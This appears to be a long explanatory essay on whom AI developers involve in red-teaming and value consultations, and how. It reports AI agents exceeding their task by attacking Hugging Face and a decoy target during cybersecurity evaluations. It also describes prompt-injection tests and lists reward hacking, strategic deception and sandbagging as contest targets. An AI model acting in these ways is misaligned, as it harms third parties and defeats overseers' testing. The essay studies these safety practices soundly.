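OpenAI turns some of the findings into automated tests. Red-teamers working on DALL-E 3 found weaknesses involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. For selected subjects, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many prompts similar to theirs, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or adequately rewrote requests that broke OpenAI's policies. The company can rerun these tests quickly and cheaply, so one tester's idea may help check models for years. But OpenAI chooses which findings to convert, and if it leaves one out, somebody may have to discover the same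 fault again.

### The people who get in

For GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers, who had backgrounds in 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. They had access to successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. Only ten people took part in the first phase, when the model was still early in development, so only a small part of the group had the earliest chance to influence it. The final phase used the ordinary iPhone app.

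The range of voices and accents in the test data helped OpenAI check whether GPT-4o performed equally well for different speakers. The variety of testers is much weaker evidence of representation, because a count of their countries and languages doesn't show whether any of them had a mandate to speak for others.

OpenAI gave fewer details about its testers when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) mentions human red-teaming and external testing for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. It doesn't state how many testers there were, where they came from or what they did for a living.

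OpenAI's full *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies one outside tester, Gray Swan, a company that develops automated red-teaming tools. Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads to make it do something else, such as steal data or spend money. It used 1,810 attacks selected from its own testing arena. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. This is more informative than a count of testers' countries, because readers can see what Gray Swan tested and how the result changed. However, the testing concerned security, and Gray Swan is a business rather than a civil-society group.

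Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 system card also places "External Red Teaming" under prompt injection. Child safety, suicide and political bias are covered in other sections. Outsiders may have helped with those too, and the heading's placement doesn't rule that out.

Developers test for harms that concern civil society. OpenAI tested Astra in long conversations with simulated users on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It also ran separate tests for users under 18 in six categories, including eating disorders and sexual content. In the simulated conversations, a reply counts as safe if it follows OpenAI's policies, so a reply that followed a mistaken policy would still count as safe. Simulation spares people from playing a suicidal teenager for hours, but it also lets whoever designs it decide what a teenager in distress is likely to say.

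### How many companies kept their promise?

In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models internally and externally, drawing on "independent domain experts". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* examines whether companies kept this promise and others. Researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, using only information the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements by discussion.

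The average score for red-teaming was 35%. Half of the companies received credit for external red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for covering all the risks that the White House listed. The scores of six of the largest developers show how much they differed:

| Company | Internal red-teaming | External red-teaming | All listed risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
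| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |

As in Apple's case, a "no" may mean only that the company published too little about its testing. The scorers also had to decide what counted as external red-teaming. Outside security researchers examined Adobe's systems, partly through a programme that pays people for reporting faults, but Adobe received no credit because the scorers did not regard this as an organised red-teaming effort.

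A "yes" also doesn't show that a company involved civil society groups. Anthropic earned its credit by working with outside biosecurity experts and taking part in a public red-teaming challenge. The White House list covered weapons, hacking, models' use of tools and control of physical systems, their ability to copy themselves, and societal risks such as discrimination. Because the commitment asks for experts, a company could get full marks for red-teaming without inviting a union, a patients' group or anyone with experience of the harms it tested. Better disclosure would make the scores more reliable, but it wouldn't change who has to be invited.

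### The terms of access

Developers choose who can test their models as well as what to test. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), supported by the Mozilla Foundation, studied access to the models of six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They reviewed company policies and interviewed outside researchers, mostly in March and April 2024. They concluded that developers act as gatekeepers and can favour research that suits their own priorities or is less threatening commercially. When developers let outsiders test a model before release, the tests mostly covered risks the companies already considered important.

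Testing without an invitation can be risky. According to an unofficial copy of OpenAI's usage rules, people may not bypass its safeguards unless the company supports the work, as with the experts in its Red Teaming Network. Harrington and Vermeulen found that researchers could lose their accounts when developers enforced their rules, and that few companies had an adequate appeals process. Some companies offered a "safe harbour", a promise of legal protection for people who report faults responsibly, but it might not be strong enough to reassure researchers.

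An academic interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) said that OpenAI had cut off their laboratory's access for violating its terms. The laboratory had been generating and evaluating harmful content, which is difficult to avoid in red-teaming. A single case can't show how often this happens, but a small charity that relied on one account could lose its whole project this way.

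Harrington and Vermeulen point out that EU law often defines researchers by their affiliation with a university or another body whose main purpose is research. This can exclude people at organisations that also campaign, even though these organisations often study the social effects of technology. A developer that adopted the same definition could turn away a children's charity because it lobbied for stricter rules, even if its research was excellent.

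Invited testers may have few guaranteed rights. Ahmad and colleagues' account of OpenAI's procedure does not set out standard confidentiality terms, a minimum period of access or a right to publish. They suggest that a developer might disclose which versions it tested, the testers' backgrounds and some of the findings that influenced its decisions, but they leave this to the developer. They describe no step in which the company tells testers what it did with their reports.

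These gaps matter more to an organisation than to an individual expert. Under a strict confidentiality agreement, a helpline might have to keep its criticisms from its own callers even after the developer had announced the helpline's involvement. A right to publish after a delay would reduce this problem, as it would for advisory councils.

Harrington and Vermeulen proposed an independently run programme to arrange access, so that developers would have less control over it. They thought their most ambitious proposals would probably need government action. They also suggested cheaper access for researchers and a faster appeals process, both of which developers could introduce on their own.

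### An open invitation with a narrow agenda

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI invited the public to test gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models that anyone could download and modify. The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, with a prize pool of $500,000. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025), who had led red-teaming at the games company Niantic, praised OpenAI for seeking help so widely. She also questioned who had decided which risks deserved attention.

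OpenAI wanted vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before, and listed the kinds that interested it:

- *Reward hacking*, where a model earns a good score without doing what its designers intended.
- *Strategic deception*, where it hides its aims.
- *Sandbagging*, where it deliberately does badly in a test, and the related problem of a model recognising that it is being tested.
- *Inappropriate tool use*, including taking data out of a system without permission.
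- *Manipulation of the chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

The contest did not focus on child sexual abuse material, harmful misinformation or emotional attachments to chatbots that could end in tragedy. There are good reasons not to ask the public to produce abuse material, which would be illegal in many countries. OpenAI argued that thousands of independent people might find subtle flaws that a smaller group would miss. Neither reason fully explains why the contest did not focus on emotional attachment, which adult volunteers could study legally.

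The demand for novelty may have excluded more than the list did. Weedon found it unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about and whether it had dealt with them. A youth worker who had seen a hundred teenagers become dependent on chatbots would have had strong evidence of a serious problem but nothing new to enter. A contest for undiscovered faults is a sensible addition to safety testing if the company also has a way to hear about known faults it hasn't fixed.

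OpenAI also told entrants how to evaluate their findings and present them to a judging panel. The company said every new issue could become a reusable test, which suggests it valued faults others could reproduce. This is a reasonable scientific standard and makes false alarms less likely, but it is easier to meet when a model cheats on a programming task than when it slowly discourages someone from seeing friends. Weedon wanted OpenAI to report how it weighed different perspectives, which risks it chose to reduce and whether the findings led to any changes.

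OpenAI had released these two models before the contest, under a licence that allowed people to keep, change and sell them. It could not recall the copies if a contestant found something dangerous, but it could use the findings to improve later models.

At least some of the risks OpenAI selected have since proved important. In July 2026 its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later built a test that gave models extremely difficult hacking puzzles and placed a decoy outside the assigned task, to see whether they would attack it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. If charities alone had set the priorities in 2025, they might well have missed this problem.

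### How testers' own choices define harm

Even if outsiders controlled the agenda, someone would still have to judge what counts as harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts for testing models. All had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The interviewees were not a sample of the testers whom developers invite, but the study shows how a dataset's creators can pass on their assumptions to everyone who uses it.

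Ten of the 22 reused existing datasets and often accepted their categories of harm. One participant concentrated on prompts about illegal activity because he considered them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another team, working on social stigma, asked people for examples and reviewed earlier research, but kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the United States. The team could therefore have dropped a stigma that mattered mainly in India, even if nobody had argued that it was harmless.

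Local knowledge can also affect how testers judge an answer. One participant compared a model's English and Chinese replies to a question about whether using a phone for a long time damages eyesight. The English reply was harsh and alarming, while the Chinese one dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. A tester who read only one language would have missed the contrast. Another participant was unsure whether to count prompts about cannabis as harmful because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

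Most participants studied single question-and-answer exchanges, and only three studied longer conversations. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also found that participants tended to think about risks to people in general, without asking how those risks might differ for children or older adults. None had red-teamed with specialists from outside computer science, although some saw value in it. Moving red-teaming from a company to a university might therefore not bring in much knowledge that the company lacked.

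People affected by a harm would bring their own assumptions too. A bereaved parent might focus on suicide and overlook discrimination, while a disability group might do the opposite. Developers could ask each of them to write test questions separately. The developers could then publish the categories of questions and state which ones they left out. They would still have to choose what to test, but outsiders could challenge their choices.

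### Why some tests need specialists

Developers can best justify restricting access when they test for knowledge of weapons or advanced hacking. One interviewee in the study of datasets noted that only a professional can judge whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate. Another pointed out that a model may answer a dangerous question with instructions that wouldn't work. A lay tester might report a harmless answer as dangerous or, worse, miss a dangerous one.

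Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because more capable models will take more expertise to evaluate. They also warn that a new way around a safeguard could help criminals if it became public. The risk is considerable for a model like Astra, which, according to OpenAI, can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. Giving hundreds of people access to a version without safeguards would create some of the danger that red-teaming is meant to prevent.

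The same argument supports inviting different specialists for different harms. A youth worker may quickly recognise signs that a chatbot is isolating a fifteen-year-old from her friends, which a biologist has no special ability to judge. The youth worker can usually do this with the finished product, without access to a dangerous version. An organisation needs no access at all to propose that a developer test for a particular harm, and the developer can reply without revealing how anyone might attack the model.

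Outsiders could also help decide how bad a result has to be before a company delays a release. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and more work to include the public's views on how models should behave. Gray Swan's result for Astra, an attack success rate of 8.5%, is a clear improvement on 27.0%, but whether it is low enough depends on what people stand to lose when an attack succeeds. Those people could reasonably ask for a say in setting the limit before the company knows its score.

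## Whom do public consultations represent, and does what they say reach the model?

Developers mostly choose red-teamers for their skills, whereas a public consultation, unlike a panel of experts, lets them claim to represent the public. That claim means little unless the answers also change the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described a consultation in enough detail for outsiders to trace the answers at least part of the way to the model.

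### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked a sample of Americans to propose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic was already training its Claude models with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles called a "constitution". A model compares possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and its choices become training material. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers replaced Anthropic's list with one from the public to see what changed.

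The survey company PureSpectrum recruited a sample of 1,002 adults that resembled the American population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not set a quota for race because they depended on the company's tools for tracking demographics.

They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI by asking whether candidates had read news articles about it or discussed it with family and friends. An earlier pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. That left about two in five who had not, and chatbots can affect people who have never discussed them. The quotas kept the right number of older and poorer people in the sample, but those selected probably knew more about AI than other people of their age and income.

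Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and had to cast 30 votes before proposing one. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution, because people in a pilot without examples had been confused about what to propose. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

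Only 275 statements remained after moderation. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything too badly phrased to understand. They also removed proposals that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no means of reporting anything. That reason is technically sound, but the company could build the means, and the public may have strong views on whether a chatbot should alert somebody to a crime or a suicide risk.

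### From votes to training

The researchers did not simply keep the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, and the researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group likely to agree with it:

*score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)*

Suppose 95% of the larger group (708 members) and 50% of the smaller one (386 members) support a statement. About 79% of people overall would then agree with it, though the two groups add up to more than the 1,002 participants reported. The statement would score 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.475, and fail, because the cut-off was 0.723. A statement supported by 86% of each group would score about 0.74 and pass.

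*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper on how developers give models their values, oversimplifies the process by describing it as a kind of majority rule. The scoring was designed to stop a large group from overriding a smaller one, but it protects only groups large enough for the software to find. If 20 people in a group the software missed all rejected a statement that 95% of everybody else supported, the statement would still score about 0.86 and pass easily.

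The researchers set the cut-off for public statements. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. This made the two lists comparable and reduced the risk that training would fail. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Several people made these judgements independently and settled their differences by consensus, but none of them was a participant in the consultation.

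Huang and colleagues disclosed these choices and published the data and code for others to check. They did not ask participants whether the finished constitution expressed what they had meant.

### What changed in the model

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on making answers easy to understand, including for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's focused more on what to avoid.

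The models differed most clearly on a test of social bias, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give it enough information to answer. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories, and the gap was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. The two models performed about equally in language and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

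When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's principles explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political questions, however, the public's model seems to have refused more often. Its answers were also two to three percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum than the other model's were. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, so a developer could follow their wishes about how it should behave without making it share their opinions.

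These results show that public input can change a model, but not that the model followed any particular principle. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated it. The public also didn't decide what should happen when principles conflict, which left that to the model. For example, a participant might want a chatbot to be both honest and kind without saying which matters more when it talks to a frightened patient.

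The trained model was an experiment, but one result also reached a product. In the March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic reported adding a principle on respect for disability rights and credited this research. It is only one principle in a whole constitution, but its route from participants to product is unusually clear.

### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

OpenAI first funded experiments by outside teams, giving ten of them $100,000 each from May 2023 to develop ways for the public to influence AI. The Decoder reports that many of the teams found that public opinion changed frequently, and that recruiting people across digital and cultural divides was difficult. A developer that consults people only once may therefore be relying on views they no longer hold.

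The company then ran its own consultation on the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. About a third lived in the United States. Participants could explain their views in their own language but had to be able to read English, which probably excluded most people in several of these countries. OpenAI published figures on the participants' backgrounds but did not mention whether it paid them. In the main text of their paper, Huang and colleagues give a wage (at least $15.50 an hour) only for the raters who compared the finished models, not for the 1,002 people whose views went into the constitution.

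OpenAI asked each participant to review 5 to 20 invented prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. Participants ranked four possible replies to each prompt, explained their ranking, and rated a list of criteria for a good answer, to which they could add their own. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec.

To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the document. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

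The 80% figure is a weaker endorsement of the Model Spec than it may seem. Participants judged the model's replies, not the rules themselves, so they may have disliked rules that never came up in the prompts. The model had also been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI accepts probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from that earlier training rather than from the rules.

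### Adopted, deferred or refused

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In the first, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Model Spec and tested whether those changes would bring it closer to the participants' rankings. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed in one conversation that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. But a researcher can't read the answers of a million people, so OpenAI expects to need automation if it consults more widely.

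OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others to later work, and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical. It said the adopted changes would appear in the next version. It also warned that public input was less likely to change the rules with the highest authority, which apply across the whole platform.

OpenAI's explanations for not adopting some proposals mostly concern political persuasion and erotica. It argued that participants had judged each reply in isolation. Someone might reasonably accept a persuasive political message in a single conversation but object to a system that could produce millions of them. OpenAI also argued that participants had considered erotica without weighing children's safety or users' emotional reliance on the chatbot. Members of its well-being council later raised the same two concerns about adult mode.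 OpenAI therefore had conflicting advice on erotica from the participants and the council members, and it decided how much each should count.

OpenAI acknowledges that it did not take its final proposals back to the participants, and that an automated process may not confer enough legitimacy because people find it harder to understand. A change to the Model Spec also has to affect how the models behave. Before the consultation, OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that its models were following the document much better than they had the previous May, but still had significant room for improvement.

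In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) also used the answers to build a public dataset of 986 prompts, each with criteria for a good reply. In a follow-up, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones ranked fresh replies to 140 of the prompts. Individual participants preferred the reply favoured by the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria correctly predicted about 75% of the comparisons in the participants' combined ranking, so the dataset is a more reliable guide to the average participant than to any one person.

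The dataset comes in a full version and a shorter core version, which treat unusual opinions differently. In the full version's scoring, a criterion that one person wrote and rated highly still counts about half as much as one that 17 people rated equally highly. The core version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues say it often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. Developers will be tempted to use the core version because it is tidier.

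### What a sample of 1,000 can't show

Both companies consulted about 1,000 people, which is a common size for an opinion poll. If a survey draws people at random, its margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

*1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)*

where *p* is the share who gave an answer and *n* is the number of people who responded. For 1,000 people who split evenly, this comes to about 3 percentage points. The margin is much larger for a small group within the sample:

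| Group's share of the population | Expected number in a sample of 1,000 | Margin if the group splits evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 3 points |
| 10% | 100 | 10 points |
| 5% | 50 | 14 points |
| 2% | 20 | 22 points |

Suppose a disability affects 2% of the population, and 10 of the 20 people with it in a sample of 1,000 want a chatbot to alert a relative when they seem distressed. The true figure among everyone with the disability could be anywhere from about 28% to 72%, so the developer can't tell from the survey whether most of them want the alert. A random draw could also easily include 12 or 28 people with the disability instead of the expected 20. Whether all 20 wanted the alert or none did would change the overall result by only 2 points, which is less than the margin of error for the whole sample.

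A general survey would need about 50,000 people to reduce this group's margin of error to 3 points. Recruiting extra members of the group directly would be much cheaper, but the developer first has to decide which groups matter. Neither company chose its participants purely at random, so the formula leaves out any error that comes from who was willing or able to take part.

Even fewer people voted on each statement. In the Polis exercise, 38,252 votes on 275 statements average about 139 votes each. An even split among 139 people has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and a group that makes up 2% of the population would contribute about three of those people. Huang and colleagues decided not to analyse votes by demographic group, both to protect privacy and to avoid claiming that a handful of participants spoke for a whole community. That restraint seems right, but it means the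 published analysis doesn't show whether disabled participants supported the principles about disability.

In OpenAI's dataset, about 17 people on average assessed each prompt. If the company assigned them at random, there would be a 71% chance that a given prompt was seen by nobody from a group making up 2% of the participants. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Seventeen people from around the world can judge whether a reply is clear and polite, but they may not include anyone who knows how polygynous families in rural Senegal live.

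### Who writes the questions

People in a perfectly representative sample can still have no say in which questions are asked. If a company asks a million people to rank four chatbot replies to a distressed teenager, it will learn which reply they like best, but not whether they think a chatbot should be talking to her at all.

Anthropic's participants had more freedom than OpenAI's because they could propose principles and vote on each other's ideas. OpenAI chose the topics from particular sections of its Model Spec and wrote the prompts. Its participants could add criteria, but nobody else saw them, so the suggestions could not win support. Neither group could vote on whether the company should release a model or who should be allowed to use it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not cover organisational or governance decisions and warn that it could distract from those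 decisions.

OpenAI's narrower format has merit because a choice between concrete answers can reveal more than a vote on a principle. People may agree that a chatbot should be respectful and then disagree about actual replies. Huang and colleagues thought that examples of a model's behaviour would have helped their participants. But a developer could show people real replies and also let them suggest subjects for the next round.

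Some of the people most affected want to be involved much earlier. In *As AI Companions Reshape Teen Life, Neurodivergent Youth Deserve a Voice*, Weinberger (2025), an autistic advocate and policy researcher, argues that real inclusion means "shaping the agenda, not just speaking at the end". He wants developers to set up paid councils of young and neurodivergent people, tell them about major launches in advance, and have them test long conversations as well as single prompts. He also wants developers to open important changes to public comment, then publish a summary of the feedback and explain what they changed.

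Parental alerts are an example of where such a council could help. Weinberger points out that an alert might reveal a teenager's sexual orientation or gender identity to a family she doesn't trust, when mistrust of the adults around her may be why she confided in a chatbot. Participants who only rank the wording of an alert have no obvious place to raise this risk. A teenager who had been in that position would probably raise it if someone asked her before the company built the feature.

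### Whom Anthropic consulted in 2026

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long description of the character and values the company wants Claude to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that its content directly shapes the model's behaviour. The main author, Amanda Askell, leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, helped gather outside input, and several Claude models commented on drafts.

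Anthropic used a broad sample of the public for its 2023 experiment, but a much smaller, chosen group of outside reviewers for the constitution that governs its product. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, counted fifteen names in the document's acknowledgements. Two were Catholic clergy: Brendan McGuire, a Californian pastor with a degree in computer science and mathematics, and Paul Tighe, an Irish bishop with a background in moral theology. Such people can criticise an argument about virtue in more depth than a survey respondent with a few minutes to spare. But fifteen invited reviewers can't be a sample of the public, and a name in the acknowledgements doesn't show what the person suggested or whether the authors accepted it.

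Anthropic then began meeting religious groups. In late March, about 15 Christian leaders from churches, universities and business spent two days at its headquarters, according to a Washington Post account carried by Business Report (2026). They discussed Claude's moral development with staff and had a private dinner with senior researchers. People from several other traditions, including Judaism, Hinduism and Sikhism, attended a meeting in late April. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that by 19 May the company had spoken to scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It planned to approach legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next.

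Little is public about how Anthropic chose these people. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that Greg Cootsona, who runs AI and Faith, an organisation that advises technology companies on ethics, was invited by e-mail. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at a Catholic university's ethics centre, was invited through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for suggestions. Both were well qualified, but others with as much to say may have been left out because they lacked such connections.

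Green told the Washington Post, in remarks reproduced in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?*, that some of the Christians at first wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, and allies of President Trump had accused it of lobbying for excessive regulation. Green came away convinced that the staff were sincere and wanted to learn. He told Scientific American that participants were unsure what would happen to the information they had provided. In the same article, Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, doubted that it was worth trying to establish executives' sincerity and suggested judging what companies do and noting what their business model rewards.

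Anthropic has described one practical result of a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation. Participants kept returning to how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Staff then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Anthropic reports that Claude often used it just before consequential actions, and that rates of misaligned behaviour were markedly lower on several internal tests when the tool was part of its decision process. The company gave no figures and had not yet worked out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to think. Still, the experiment shows how a conversation can affect safety research without a vote.

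The meetings came after Anthropic had published the constitution, so they could affect only later versions. Anthropic promises to revise the document, but *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution*, a detailed commentary, points out that the company doesn't specify who must approve a change. Outsiders therefore don't know whom they would have to persuade.

Anthropic also invited criticism from anyone who read the constitution. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues responded in *Claude's AI Constitution Series* for the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who work on online safety. They urged the company to base its undefined ethical terms on human-rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Anthropic's 2023 constitution had drawn on. The institute didn't need an individual invitation to respond in public and could choose its own subject, but Anthropic had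 not promised to reply to its critics.

### How projects find their participants

Recruiting through acquaintances is common in participatory AI. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined how 37 AI projects had found their participants. The team collected projects from earlier reviews, conference papers and searches, deliberately including different kinds of participation, and stopped when no new types of recruitment appeared. Two researchers sorted the projects by who took part, who recruited them and how.

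The projects mostly recruited people who would use the system to make decisions or who supplied and labelled its data. People whom a system affected indirectly were easier to leave out. For example, the developers of one tool for health workers did not recruit patients. AI researchers or practitioners usually started the recruitment, most often by approaching organisations. Many projects recorded too little for Kim and colleagues to determine how participants had been found.

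The team also interviewed five researchers who had worked on such projects, four of them academics and one at a non-profit. All five relied heavily on personal networks. Approaching strangers worked less well. One interviewee's colleague had e-mailed dozens of local non-profits without setting up a single collaboration. But another interviewee warned that researchers who stay within their own networks end up "talking to the same people with the same interests". A third regretted leaving out a relevant group, because even a small and biased sample would have been better than none, although including the group could have added years to the project.

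Finding the right partner did not guarantee a lasting effect. Three of the five interviewees said non-profits were no longer using the systems built for them. In some cases the researchers had moved on, and in others the organisation had changed how it collected data. Partners sometimes gained other things, such as funding or better records.

Kim and colleagues chose the 37 projects for variety, so their findings don't show how often each practice occurs across the field. They found interviewees through their own contacts and did not interview any community groups. Most of the evidence comes from academic projects rather than companies like OpenAI. But the study helps explain why a developer that wants to talk to a small community usually ends up talking to an organisation.

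### When an organisation speaks for a group

An organisation with a mandate can often represent a small group better than 20 survey respondents can. Suppose an association of autistic adults has 3,000 members and elects its board. It can ask all of them about a proposed feature, spend a month discussing the answers and send a delegate who knows the arguments. If the delegate agrees to something that the members oppose, they can replace her. The association can also object that the developer is asking the wrong question, which a survey respondent can't easily do.

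The association would still be unrepresentative of the public, and perhaps of autistic people too. People who join and vote tend to have more time and stronger opinions, and those who need the most support may find it hardest to take part. An organisation run by parents of autistic people might disagree with the association on almost everything. The developer should therefore ask how many members an organisation has, how it consulted them and who is missing.

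It is less clear whom a religious leader represents. A bishop may know a lot about what worries his parishioners, but they did not elect him and he may disagree with many of them. If Anthropic invites him as a moral theologian, it gets his expertise, but it could treat his advice as the church's position only if the church had chosen him as its delegate.

Surveys and organisations are useful for different decisions. A representative sample is a good way to find out how formal most people want a chatbot to be, since everyone has roughly the same stake in the answer, but a poor way to settle whether the chatbot should alert parents when a teenager seems distressed. Most adults might favour the alerts, while an organisation of young people who had been thrown out of their homes might oppose them. Even if the survey and the organisation both reported these views accurately, the developer would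 have to decide how much weight to give the people who would be harmed if the majority were wrong, and a larger survey would not help with that.

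## How much unpaid time does participation take, and who bears it?

Neither the companies nor researchers appear to have published a count of the unpaid hours that outsiders give to AI developers, so the total is unknown. An association that spends a month asking its members about a chatbot feature, for example, needs someone to write to them, run the meetings and summarise the answers. If the developer doesn't pay for this work, someone else has to fund it or do it unpaid. Who bears that burden is easier to work out, because it depends mainly on what participants get in return.

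### What participants get in return

| Reward | Example | Who pays if the work takes longer than planned |
|---|---|---|
| A salary from another employer | A university researcher who tests a model | The university or its funders |
| Pay by the hour | The raters who compared the two models in Anthropic's 2023 experiment | Whoever runs the exercise |
| An honorarium, meaning a fixed sum for a meeting or session | The $7 a meeting that citizen leaders in Philadelphia received in the 1960s | The participant |
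| A chance of a prize | Entrants in OpenAI's 2025 red-teaming contest | The entrant |
| Access or credit | Artists who try out an unreleased video generator | The participant |
| Nothing | A charity that reports dangerous posts to a social media company | The charity and its donors |

Attending the same meeting can cost some people much more than others. Most of the founding members of OpenAI's well-being council held university posts, so they can probably attend a meeting on full salary even if the company doesn't pay them. A bereaved parent who works in a shop might lose a day's wages.

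Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, describe a similar mix among red-teamers. Companies employ or contract specialists, such as doctors and security analysts, for their knowledge. Outsourcing firms supply contractors who are paid by the hour or task and usually follow set guidelines. Gig workers on sites such as Prolific are paid per task. Volunteers, including ordinary users and people from communities that AI affects, take part out of interest or to learn. Members of the public volunteered in 2023 at DEF CON, a security conference.

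In this scheme, people with lived experience of a harm mostly appear among the volunteers. For example, a doctor who knows what a wrong dose can do may get a contract, while a patient who has taken one may only be asked to volunteer. The paper, a short argument by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, gives no pay rates or headcounts, so it can't show how many people work on each set of terms.

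Automated testing could reduce the hours people spend on red-teaming. Zhang and colleagues accept that it saves time and money but warn against repeating what happened in content moderation, where workers check social media posts against a platform's rules. Platforms automated part of that work to cut costs, then expected moderators to keep up with the faster pace without more support. Software that flags harmless posts can also add to moderators' workload. Zhang and colleagues would prefer tools that build on people's skills, for instance by generating many variations of a prompt an expert has written. Such a tool would make each hour a volunteer works more valuable to the developer, but the volunteer would still be unpaid.

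### Meta's Trusted Partners

The best-documented case of unpaid safety work by civil society is Meta's Trusted Partner programme, which concerns social media rather than AI models. It gives selected organisations a special channel for reporting dangerous content on Facebook and Instagram. In February 2023 it had 465 partners covering 122 countries, from grassroots groups in war zones to international human-rights organisations. Meta does not pay them for taking part.

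Most of what is known about the partners' side comes from Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023). Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media around the world, has itself been a partner since at least 2018. It proposed a joint review to Meta in 2021, and Meta agreed but withdrew in 2022. Internews then did the review without Meta, using interviews, surveys and informal discussions with 24 partners from every major region.

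Those 24 were just over 5% of the total, and they were not a random sample. Meta keeps its list of partners private for their safety and declined to tell them about the review, so Internews could approach only organisations it already knew. Internews also included its own experience. Partners with a grievance may have been keener to talk, and Internews kept the others anonymous, so readers can't check their accounts. The review is therefore good evidence that certain problems occurred, but weak evidence of how common they were.

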